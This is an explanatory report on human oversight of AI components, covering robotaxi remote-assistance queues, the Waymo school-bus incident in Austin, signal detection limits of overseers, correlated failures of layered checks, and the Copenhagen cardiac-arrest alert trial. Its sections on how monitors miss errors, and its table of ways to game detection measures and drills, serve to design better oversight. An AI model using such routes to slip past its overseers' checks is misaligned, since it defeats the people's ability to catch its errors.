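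Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection than remote advice does. At 10 mph, a delay of 300 milliseconds means the operator sees the car about 1.3 metres behind its true position, and the command to brake takes further time to arrive. The operator may also have an incomplete view of the scene. A car that only receives advice can check an outdated suggestion against its current sensor data, but this works only if the car recognises the danger.

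Remote driving also occupies an operator for longer than answering a question does. If moving one car takes five minutes, 70 operators can move 840 cars an hour, whereas they could answer 4,200 one-minute questions. Remote driving is useful for a few stuck cars, but it would make a large backlog worse.

### How the queue grows

A team with plenty of spare time can fall behind within minutes, as in this example. The 70 agents and 3,000 vehicles match Waymo's disclosure, but the request rates and the minute per request are invented, because Waymo doesn't publish those figures.

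If each request takes one minute, 70 agents can handle 70 × 60 = 4,200 requests an hour. If every vehicle sends one request every two hours, 1,500 requests arrive each hour, and the agents are busy just over a third of the time. A manager might reasonably conclude from this average that the company has too many agents.

Now suppose that a blackout affects 1,000 of the vehicles, which send six requests an hour each, while the other 2,000 carry on as before. Demand becomes

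1,000 × 6 + 2,000 × 0.5 = 7,000 requests an hour.

The agents fall behind by 2,800 requests an hour, or about 47 a minute. After ten minutes, about 470 requests are waiting, and a new one waits nearly 7 minutes for an agent.

The backlog won't keep growing at 47 a minute, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send another request. If each affected car drives for ten minutes between an answer and its next request, the queue levels off when requests take a little over 8 minutes each, with about 460 of the 1,000 affected cars standing still at any moment. It could be worse in practice, since each stationary car may block others, which then send their own requests.

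Cars outside the blackout also wait over 8 minutes, because they share the same agents. A power cut in San Francisco could delay a car in Phoenix, unless the company reserves some agents for the rest of the fleet.

In a real queue, some requests would disappear without an answer. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. This lightens the everyday workload, but the blackout showed that not every car can be counted on to do so.

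### Six remedies and their risks

The table applies each remedy to the example, in which the agents can handle 4,200 requests an hour and face 7,000.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | 117 agents can just keep up | Most are idle on ordinary days and lose practice |
| Request priorities | Urgent requests get quick answers; the total stays at 7,000 | A car that the system ranks wrongly waits even longer |
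| Group instructions | If affected cars then send two requests an hour, demand falls to 3,000 | One wrong instruction reaches 1,000 cars |
| Wider machine authority | If affected cars return to their normal rate, demand falls to 1,500 | Nobody catches the errors that confirmation used to prevent |
| Fewer vehicles | If half the affected cars park, demand falls to 4,000 | People lose transport when they may need to leave the area |
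| A fallback off the road | Demand stays at 7,000, but waiting cars block less traffic | Cars move while unsure, and parking space may run out |

Extra staff help only if they can start within minutes. The 47 additional agents would also be too few for a larger event, since a blackout affecting 2,000 cars would need about 208 agents in total. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add people, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of available taxis. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

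Setting priorities requires information that a car may not have. A car can detect that it has stopped in a traffic lane, but not that an ambulance needs the street in four minutes. The city's dispatchers must be able to move a car up the queue, so they need a staffed phone line. The system must also detect when an urgent car is stuck behind a low-priority one.

With a group instruction, an overseer might tell every car in the affected area that the lights are out and to treat each junction as a four-way stop. This saves a lot of work, but the instruction will be wrong at some junctions because a police officer is directing traffic there. Remote agents also make mistakes. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes one who wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, and the car drove past the bus. A second person should check any group instruction, which should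 cover a stated area and expire automatically.

Waymo chose to let its cars decide more on their own. An agent's confirmation may not be worth an 8-minute wait in a traffic lane, even if it is worth a one-minute wait. Waymo hasn't published how often agents stopped a car from making a mistake, so outsiders can't judge whether the change made the junctions safer.

Reducing the number of vehicles works best before the streets fill up, because cars on their way to a parking place may still need help. A company can work out a limit beforehand. In the example, the 70 agents can support at most 533 cars in the blackout area, so the company could either keep fewer than that in any one district or decide in advance which cars to park.

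The fallback deserves attention first because it limits the damage if the staffing estimate is wrong. Smith has argued for years that the engineering standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Under that standard, a "level 4" car must reach a safe state without human help, whereas a "level 3" car can rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it stops in an active lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not. A long queue for remote help mostly delays the car's own passenger, unless the car can't reliably reach the kerb by itself, in which case the queue may also delay an ambulance.

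### The Senate inquiry

Senator Edward J. Markey tried to obtain the numbers needed for such a calculation. In February 2026 he sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote workers, and his office published the results on 31 March. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive human help.

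The companies mostly defended withholding the figures as a way to protect trade secrets. Waymo added that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since they send requests even when they could confidently proceed. Cummings, quoted in Futurism, offered the less generous explanation that the figures would show how far the cars are from true autonomy. Waymo's argument is reasonable for driving skill, but for staffing, the number of requests is what matters, whether or not the car needed help, and the companies could give it to a regulator in confidence.

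The report also criticises the companies' communication delays. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit. Waymo was the only company with remote workers abroad. About half of its agents are in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. Their typical delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for agents in the United States.

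These delays would matter a lot for remote driving, but they are tiny compared with the waits in San Francisco. Markey had asked the better question of how long a person takes, on average and at worst, to start dealing with a request. Waymo answered that the complete exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but did not give the worst case, which a fire chief would need to know.

Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate further and said he was working on legislation. In July, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency responders.

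### The Texas rules

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, requires a company to obtain state authorisation before it carries passengers or goods commercially in vehicles without a human driver. The company must also give the state's public safety department a plan for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. The plan must explain how to reach a fleet support specialist who is available whenever the vehicle is operating, how to remove the vehicle from the road and tow it, and how to recognise whether automated driving is switched on.

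According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the authorisation requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026. Operating without authorisation or a plan is a criminal offence, and each day counts as a separate offence. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists plans from Waymo, Tesla and many others.

The plan should help an officer who faces one stopped car, but the statute sets no staffing ratio and no maximum time for answering a call. Waymo already had a responder hotline in San Francisco, so a company could meet the Texas requirement and still leave a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes. The law also requires every vehicle to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails, which it defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. It doesn't require the vehicle to leave the traffic lane, and Smith wants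 the engineering standard to close that gap.

Enforcement takes longer than a blackout. The state may restrict or suspend an authorisation if a vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, but it must first give the company a reasonable time to correct the problem. It isn't clear whether blocking an ambulance would meet that threshold. Cities can't step in, because the law forbids them to regulate automated vehicles. A fire department that receives one of these plans can still ask the company how quickly someone would answer its call if several hundred cars stopped at once, and who at the company could order them all off the road.

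## Whether overseers notice errors, and how to test it

A remote agent can answer a car's question within seconds and still be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way stopped for it, then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out.

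This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. There was no crash. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and the taxi had at first behaved better than they did.

The agent had a fairly easy task because it was a clear day, the car was standing still, and the question had a yes-or-no answer. If a person can get this wrong, an organisation shouldn't assume that its overseers will notice subtler errors, and it has to measure how many they notice.

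### What the Austin case establishes

Investigators have established what the agent answered and what the car did next, but not why the agent gave that answer. Nobody has published what the agent's screen showed or how long the agent looked at it. The picture may have been poor, or the agent may have misread it or pressed the wrong button. Four cars had already driven past the bus when the answer came, which may have made it look as if the signals were off. Each of these explanations would need a different remedy.

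It is also unclear why the car accepted the answer. All seven companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and the office thinks this incident casts doubt on that. The office also asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither explanation seems likely, though nobody has ruled them out. The agent was in Michigan, while the agents whom Waymo allows to work with foreign licences are abroad. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds would matter little, because the bus stood still long enough for four cars to pass it.

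The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) went further than the evidence, because the NTSB had called its information preliminary and had not determined a probable cause. In January, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months. The NTSB has since added an incident on 25 March to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

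An earlier software fault probably didn't cause the January incident. After an update in autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo described this fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and said it had corrected all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The filing doesn't mention remote agents, whereas the car in January waited for a remote agent's answer before moving. But the corrected software still let the car pass the bus on the basis of one wrong answer.

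Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, so in November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether it had been adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but a car is cited only if someone catches it, and schools were on summer holiday for part of that period.

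### Monitoring as signal detection

Psychologists analyse this kind of work with signal detection theory, which grew out of problems such as spotting an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. When an AI component takes a wrong action, it is a hit if the overseer flags it and a miss if the overseer lets it pass. Flagging a right action is a false alarm. In Austin, the agent had to detect the active signals, so the "No" was a miss.

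Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is wrong, and that an overseer flags 90% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. Over 100,000 actions, she makes

100 × 90% = 90 correct flags and 99,900 × 5% = 4,995 false ones.

The overseer notices nearly every error, but only 90 of her 5,085 flags (1.8%) are correct, so the people who receive her flags may start to ignore them.

She could respond by flagging less. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell wrong actions from right ones, called sensitivity or d′, from how much evidence she wants before she flags something, called her criterion. In the standard model,

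d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. Her d′ is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. If she becomes strict enough to bring false alarms down to 0.1% and her sensitivity stays the same, her hit rate falls to about 43%. Around 30% of her flags are then correct, so she looks much more reliable, but she now misses about 57 of every 100 errors, compared with 10 before.

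The better criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With errors this rare, flagging 90% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones is the best setting if a miss does roughly 600 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio seems reasonable when a miss means overlooking a walker and a false alarm means taking a second look at a gully. The same setting may be far too cautious for a taxi that blocks a street whenever someone flags it. A clearer picture or more time can improve sensitivity, while telling people to be careful mostly changes the criterion.

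People also tend to need stronger evidence before reporting an error when errors are rare, even if nobody tells them to be stricter. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe later found a similar effect among breast radiologists by slipping test cases into a clinic's ordinary workload. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in those cases, but only 12% when they read the same cases in a batch where half contained cancer. Overseers face the same difficulty when an AI component rarely makes mistakes.

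### Taking over, catching errors and doing better together

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm. In handover, the least demanding, a person takes control when the machine fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, the most demanding, people intervene so selectively that they and the machine together do better than either alone.

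Handover research has mostly involved drivers. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control from an automated car. The averages in individual test conditions ranged from under 1 second to nearly 20. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or tablet, and faster if they had already done one takeover in the experiment, which supports the use of drills.

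A car travelling at 13 metres per second covers 35 metres in 2.7 seconds. By then the driver may have touched the wheel without understanding the situation, which helps to explain why Saghafian and colleagues cite a time ten times as long for recovering from another task. Many of these studies used simulators, and the drivers usually got an alarm, whereas the drone's overseer gets none when the detector misses a walker.

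Overseers seem to find errors harder to notice as the machine does more. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood less of what was happening and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action, which for the drone is roughly the difference between drawing boxes and recommending which sectors to close.

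The pattern comes from only eighteen experiments and may not hold everywhere. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find the trade-off in 2020 when they tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Experienced crews who know their plant well may cope better than participants in simpler experiments. But an overseer can't know a trained detector nearly as well as those crews know their plant, so the older result is probably the safer guide for the fire service.

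Wrong suggestions made even experienced radiologists less accurate in a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and made some of the ratings wrong on purpose. The most experienced group rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. All of the radiologists could see the full image, so they had the evidence to reject a wrong suggestion.

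Training may not solve this either. In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors to receive either sound diagnostic advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI, but those who got the flawed advice still averaged 73%, against 85% for the others. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

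In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Working together tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate, presumably because people overrode good outputs as well as bad ones. In a Copenhagen trial, a model's alerts did not clearly improve how often emergency dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests.

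Vaccaro's result does not justify removing a fire service's overseer. The experiments mostly measured average performance on tasks where a person judged every case, and an overseer's main value may lie in preventing a few disasters that hardly affect an average. An organisation may also want to keep her even if she slightly lowers average accuracy, but it needs some evidence that she prevents the worst errors.

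### What happens to skill

An overseer who can find people in thermal images today may be worse at it after a year of using the detector, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. The best-known recent evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps during colonoscopies in late 2021. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

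All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. But the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, and differences in patients or workload may have affected the result. Three months also seems a short time to lose this much skill, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the tool was off. The fire service should take either possibility seriously, because its plan for a failed detector is to have people watch the raw video.

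### Green's objection

Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies, discussed earlier, is the most radical explanation of results like these. In a 2022 article, he reviewed 41 policies that required or recommended human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people defer to bad outputs, override good ones, and apply their own biases when deciding whether to defer or override.

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight also cause harm, because they let an agency defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the algorithm's failures. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence for public review before they start using it.

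The reply is that people fail at badly designed tasks, and organisations can redesign them. According to Gaube and colleagues, organisations can change overseers' knowledge and motivation, the machine's reliability and displays, and the time and responsibilities they give overseers. The four groups that Faas and colleagues studied came to a similar view while checking an AI system's grading. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the system's known weaknesses, and wanted to understand more about how it decided. The study recorded how people experienced the work but did not measure how many wrong grades they caught.

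A Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 105,000 women provides stronger support. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk, and two radiologists read only those with the highest risk while one read the rest. According to results published in 2025, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, and did 44% less reading. The trial shows that people and AI can do better together in high-stakes work if the task is well designed, but it doesn't show how often the radiologists noticed that the AI was wrong.

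Smaller changes can help too. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos made some participants either commit to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion or wait for the suggestion to appear. Those participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got an explanation with the suggestion. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a fire service that adopts one should expect complaints from the crew.

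Green's claim that people can't do the task is too broad, since people in the Swedish trial did difficult work well with AI. He also drew mainly on government decisions such as risk scores, which differ from watching a drone. His demand for prior evidence is much harder to reject. The successful redesigns are specific to their tasks, and a plausible design failed in Austin even though the car was stationary and the question was simple. Waymo sensibly screens its agents' driving records, colour vision and spatial recognition, but this doesn't establish how often they answer correctly. A person should count as a safeguard only after someone has measured which errors that person catches.

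### Why layers of checking do not multiply

Organisations often defend a check they haven't measured on the grounds that it adds to other checks. If a detector misses 1% of the people on the ground and an overseer misses 10%, together they miss 0.1% (1% × 10%) only if the overseer is as good at finding the people the detector misses as she is at finding everyone else.

The overseer's errors are probably not independent of the detector's. A walker under a foil blanket gives off little visible heat, so he is hard for both of them to detect. If the detector misses 1% of people and the overseer misses 60% of those, both miss 0.6% of people, six times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent.

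An ordinary test could easily overlook this. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 10,000 people on the ground, and the overseer misses 60 of those 100 and 940 of the other 9,900. Her overall miss rate is exactly 10%, the rate used in the optimistic calculation, and in a test with randomly chosen people, only about 1 in 100 would be someone the detector misses.

A second overseer with the same screen may add little. If the first misses 60 of the 100 people and the second misses 60% of those, 36 remain unfound. If the second misses the same people for the same reason, all 60 do. Multiplying two miss rates of 10% would have given only one person unfound. An overseer may also look less carefully at a picture because the detector has drawn no box, and the second overseer may relax because the first has already looked.

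The safeguards in Austin had a similar weakness. Cars tend to request help when they can't interpret a scene reliably, so their agents receive an unusually large share of difficult scenes. The car could in theory have rejected the agent's advice, but it had requested help because it was uncertain about the bus, so it was poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer. This is an inference from how the system works, since the investigators haven't explained the car's decision.

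Checks help more when they fail for different reasons. A search dog can find a walker whose body heat does not show on a camera. Similarly, a rule can keep a car stopped beside any school bus with an extended stop arm, whatever an agent says. This rule does not depend on what the agent can see on screen, but it does depend on the car detecting the arm.

### Planted errors and unannounced drills

To find out which errors its overseer catches, the fire service has to know when the detector is wrong. It can plant known errors by mixing recordings of people the detector missed with ordinary footage, then have the overseer review everything as she would on a search. Airport security has long done something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-rays its screeners see.

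Recordings test only whether the overseer notices something on a screen. In an unannounced drill on a training night, a volunteer could lie under a pine in a foil blanket while the crew searches as usual. This tests whether the overseer spots the volunteer, whether the overseer's message reaches the search leader, and whether the leader reopens the sector. In another drill, an officer could freeze the thermal picture or tell the overseer not to answer, to see whether anyone reacts. A safety officer needs to be able to end any drill at once. These drills should not be run during a real search, because a planted sighting could send a crew the wrong way.

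People and their managers respond to being measured, so the table gives four measures and the easiest ways to improve each number without improving oversight.

| Measure | What to count | How people can game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of planted errors that the overseer catches | Plant easy errors, warn the overseer, or flag everything | An outsider chooses real misses; report false interventions alongside |
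| False interventions | Share of correct outputs that she rejects or interrupts | Stop intervening in doubtful cases | Never reward a low number by itself |
| Time to a safe state | From the start of the error until nobody is in danger | Start the clock when she opens an alert, or count a car stopped in traffic as safe | Define the start and the end before the test |
| Performance late in a shift | Detection in the last hour compared with the first | Test fresh staff, or save the easy errors for the end | Choose times and errors at random, including at night |

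Drills are just as easy to game. If they are always on the first Tuesday of the month, the crew will be rested and alert for them. An officer from outside the drone unit should choose the date and tell as few people as possible. The planted recordings also need replacing, because overseers learn to recognise them.

Even an honest test will probably make the overseer seem better at catching errors than she is. Planting errors makes them more common than they are on real searches, and both Wolfe's volunteers and the breast radiologists missed a smaller share of targets when targets were more common. The fire service should therefore treat the measured rate as close to her best. Regular planted errors may also keep her alert, which is a good reason to continue them after the formal test ends.

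Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If an overseer catches 27 of 30 planted errors, her score is 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be from about 73% to 98%. Even if she caught all 30, she could still plausibly miss 1 in 10 errors in the long run. To get more data, the fire service can pool results from several overseers or share its recordings with neighbouring services that use the same detector. Pooling overseers' results may hide one who needs help.

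### Deciding when to withdraw the component

A test is useful only if a bad result leads to a change. Suppose the fire chief accepts that up to 0.2% of missing people may get past both the detector and the overseer. If the detector misses 1%, the overseer can miss at most 20% of those people, since 1% × 20% = 0.2%.

The chief can turn this into a rule. An overseer who misses 20% of hard cases has a 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, chance of catching 14 in a row. The service could therefore require an overseer to catch 14 hard planted cases without a miss, or 22 with no more than one, before it relies on the arrangement. It could withdraw the component if she later misses at least 5 of 10 such cases, which would happen only about 3% of the time if her miss rate were still 20%. These figures hold only if the cases are independent and about equally hard, so ten recordings of the same foil blanket wouldn't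 count as ten cases.

On withdrawal, the service could keep the detector's boxes but stop treating the absence of a box as a reason to close a sector. If it switched the detector off, people watching the raw video might miss 10% of the walkers, far more than the 0.6% that get past the detector and a poor overseer. A threshold for withdrawal should always compare the component with whatever would replace it.

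For a robotaxi near a school bus, the replacement is simple, because the taxi can stay away. In November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while its buses picked up and dropped off children, after documenting 19 violations. On 24 November, a regulator's official asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to the district, Waymo refused. The company told CBS News that it handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, that none of the incidents at issue involved a collision, and that it was confident its cars did better around school buses than human drivers.

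Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, disputes that comparison in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, he estimates that the cars commit school bus violations at perhaps ten times the human rate. The public can't fully check either claim without knowing how many buses the cars met and how many violations went unrecorded. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. He also asks what should make a company suspend operations, and suggests something like the penalty points that can lead to human drivers losing their licences.

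A company could set such a threshold itself before it enters a city. It might agree with the school district that after, say, three confirmed violations in a month, its cars will stay off bus routes at school times until they pass a test with staged buses. The test should include the remote agents, with recorded bus scenes mixed into their ordinary requests, because testing the software alone would not have caught the wrong answer in January.

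Companies can also game thresholds. A company can count citations instead of violations, which leaves out violations that nobody caught. It can classify each incident as a different problem, or restart the count with every software update. Waymo's car in January had already received the update that was supposed to keep it stationary beside a school bus. If the count had restarted with that update, the incident could have been recorded as the first. The school district should therefore keep the count, and should lower it after an update only once the cars and the agents have passed the test again.

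## AI in emergency calls and ambulance dispatch

Emergency call centres offer better evidence than robotaxis on whether people act on a machine's warning. In Copenhagen, the ambulance service used a call classifier, an AI component that estimates from the conversation whether the patient's heart has stopped. The service showed the classifier's alerts to staff on some live calls and hid them on others, and researchers compared what the staff did.

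### Where an alert enters the call

Centres divide the work differently, but it usually involves four roles. A call-taker questions the caller and gives instructions, such as how to give chest compressions. A clinical adviser, usually a nurse, paramedic or doctor, helps with difficult cases. A dispatcher decides which ambulance goes where, and a supervisor watches the queue of calls and moves staff where they are needed. In Copenhagen, medical dispatchers, who are nurses or paramedics with six weeks of extra training, both question the caller and decide what to send. A physician is on site to advise them.

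The usefulness of an alert depends on who receives it. A call-taker can ask again whether the patient is breathing normally. A separate dispatcher could send an ambulance sooner but hasn't heard the caller, and a supervisor could listen in but may be busy finding ambulances for other patients. Each has little time to act. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) reports that the chance of survival falls by 10% for each minute that defibrillation is delayed. It also cites evidence that call centres miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests.

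### More arrests recognised on recordings

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested a model built by the Danish company Corti on recordings of Copenhagen's emergency calls from 2014. The model turns speech into text and predicts from the text whether the call is about a cardiac arrest. Among 108,607 calls, the national registry confirmed 918 arrests that qualified for the analysis. The dispatchers recognised 665 of them (72.4%) and the model 772 (84.1%). The model's median time to recognition was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

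The model also raised more false alarms. Of the calls it flagged, 20.9% were cardiac arrests, compared with 33.0% for the dispatchers. Both had a d′, a measure of how well they distinguished arrests from other calls, of about 2.9. The model therefore found more arrests mainly because its threshold for flagging a call was lower.

The 2014 calls also show how two checks can fail together. The model recognised 117 cardiac arrests that the dispatchers missed, the dispatchers recognised 10 that the model missed, and both missed another 136. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 40. In some of those 136 calls, the caller may have said nothing that pointed to a cardiac arrest.

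The model also depends on the dispatcher's questions, which it analyses along with the caller's answers, as *To explain or not to explain?* describes. The conversation had covered whether the patient was conscious in 86.8% of the calls where only the model recognised the cardiac arrest, compared with 96.2% of those where the dispatcher recognised it. If a dispatcher relied on the model and asked fewer questions, the model would have less information to analyse.

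### The randomised trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) then tested the same model on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The model processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847. Of these, 5,242 were eligible, and a random number program decided whether the dispatcher would see each alert. When an alert was hidden, this amounted to shadow operation, since the model ran on a live call without affecting it.

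The alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen. Dispatchers could ignore it, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately. The researchers then excluded false alerts and other ineligible calls, such as those where someone had started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) before phoning, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

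| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| False alerts among all randomised calls | 2,122 of 2,581 (82.2%) | 2,161 of 2,661 (81.2%) |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15), and the alerts saved no time. But across all the calls it processed, the model recognised 85.0% of arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers.

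Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. They wrote that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that the model should produce fewer false alerts. They also calculated that if dispatchers in both groups had received and followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more urgent responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Many services might accept this 2.7% increase in urgent responses, though each extra response could delay an ambulance for someone else.

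### Why the alerts changed so little

Nobody recorded why dispatchers didn't act on the 22 correct alerts in calls where they never recognised the arrest. Distrust is a plausible explanation, because more than four in five alerts were wrong and, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool gave no reasons for its predictions. Dispatchers may also have overlooked the alert or been busy calming a caller. Unlike the bone-age radiologists, a dispatcher can check an alert by asking another question, so she doesn't have to trust it.

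The alerts generally don't seem to have come too late, since they appeared on average about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest. However, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and those who didn't see it took 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Because these figures are averages, there may also have been many calls in which the dispatcher had already recognised the arrest before the alert.

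Heightened attention in both groups is harder to rule out, because the same dispatchers handled calls in both, and alerts on earlier calls may have taught them to suspect cardiac arrest sooner. In 2014, dispatchers recognised 85% of the arrests that the model flagged, compared with 90.5% in the trial's control group. The increase fits this explanation, but a lot else could have changed in four years. A trial that assigned different dispatchers or centres to each group would avoid the problem.

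The best-supported explanation is that the alerts had little room to help. Sujan and colleagues suggest both this ceiling effect and a loss of confidence caused by false alerts. The trial included only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognise most of the cardiac arrests in those calls without an alert. At the control group's rate, dispatchers in the alert group would have missed about 30 of their 318 arrests, and they actually missed 22. The researchers sized the trial to detect a 10-point improvement, which was impossible from a starting point of 90.5%. A rough calculation from their figures puts the plausible effect between 2 points worse and 7 points better, so the alerts may have had a small benefit that the trial couldn't detect.

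An accuracy study measures how many arrests a model flags, but an alert helps a patient only if it is correct, the dispatcher hasn't already recognised the arrest, and she acts differently as a result. Recognition may not be the main obstacle to starting CPR. Where alerts were shown, dispatchers recognised 296 arrests but started CPR instructions in only 206 calls. Some callers were health professionals who may not have needed instructions, and some couldn't reach the patient. A better classifier would not help any other callers who needed instructions but didn't get them.

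The trial's servers were too small, so the model did not process about a quarter of the 226,130 calls the service received. Dispatchers couldn't tell whether the model was running unless an alert appeared. That suited a trial, but in ordinary use the screen must show when the model is off, or dispatchers may be reassured by the absence of an alert.

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, by Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, reports that Copenhagen was using the system from autumn 2020, after the trial had ended. A service that uses the system could also send each alert to a second person. The model flagged about 12 calls a day, and would have flagged about 16 if it had been running all the time, so a clinical adviser could probably listen in on each one. Another trial would be needed to find out whether that helps.

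### The pilots in France and Italy

The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) and Corti tried the system in Lombardy, Italy, and Haute-Savoie, France, in 2018 and 2019. EENA's *Detecting Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Using Artificial Intelligence*, which Corti staff helped to write, describes the AI as working alongside call handlers in real time, but the reported results come from recorded calls. The French centre planned to go live in early 2020, and the Italian service had not yet decided whether to continue.

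In a test on 3,265 calls in Lombardy, the model recognised 3.9 percentage points more cardiac arrests than the call-takers, whose judgements the researchers inferred from notes. Its false-positive rate was 3.49%, compared with 0.53% for the call-takers. In Haute-Savoie, the model's miss rate was 5.5 percentage points lower, but the test included only 117 arrests, so the difference amounts to about six calls. According to the report, the French model saved more than two minutes per arrest on average, but nobody had yet confirmed this on live calls.

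About half of the French calls and 42% of the Italian ones were cardiac arrests. In an ordinary call centre, the share is closer to 1%, or 100 arrests in 10,000 calls. A false-positive rate of 3.49% would produce about 346 false alerts among the other 9,900 calls, so even if the model found every arrest, more than three-quarters of its alerts would be wrong.

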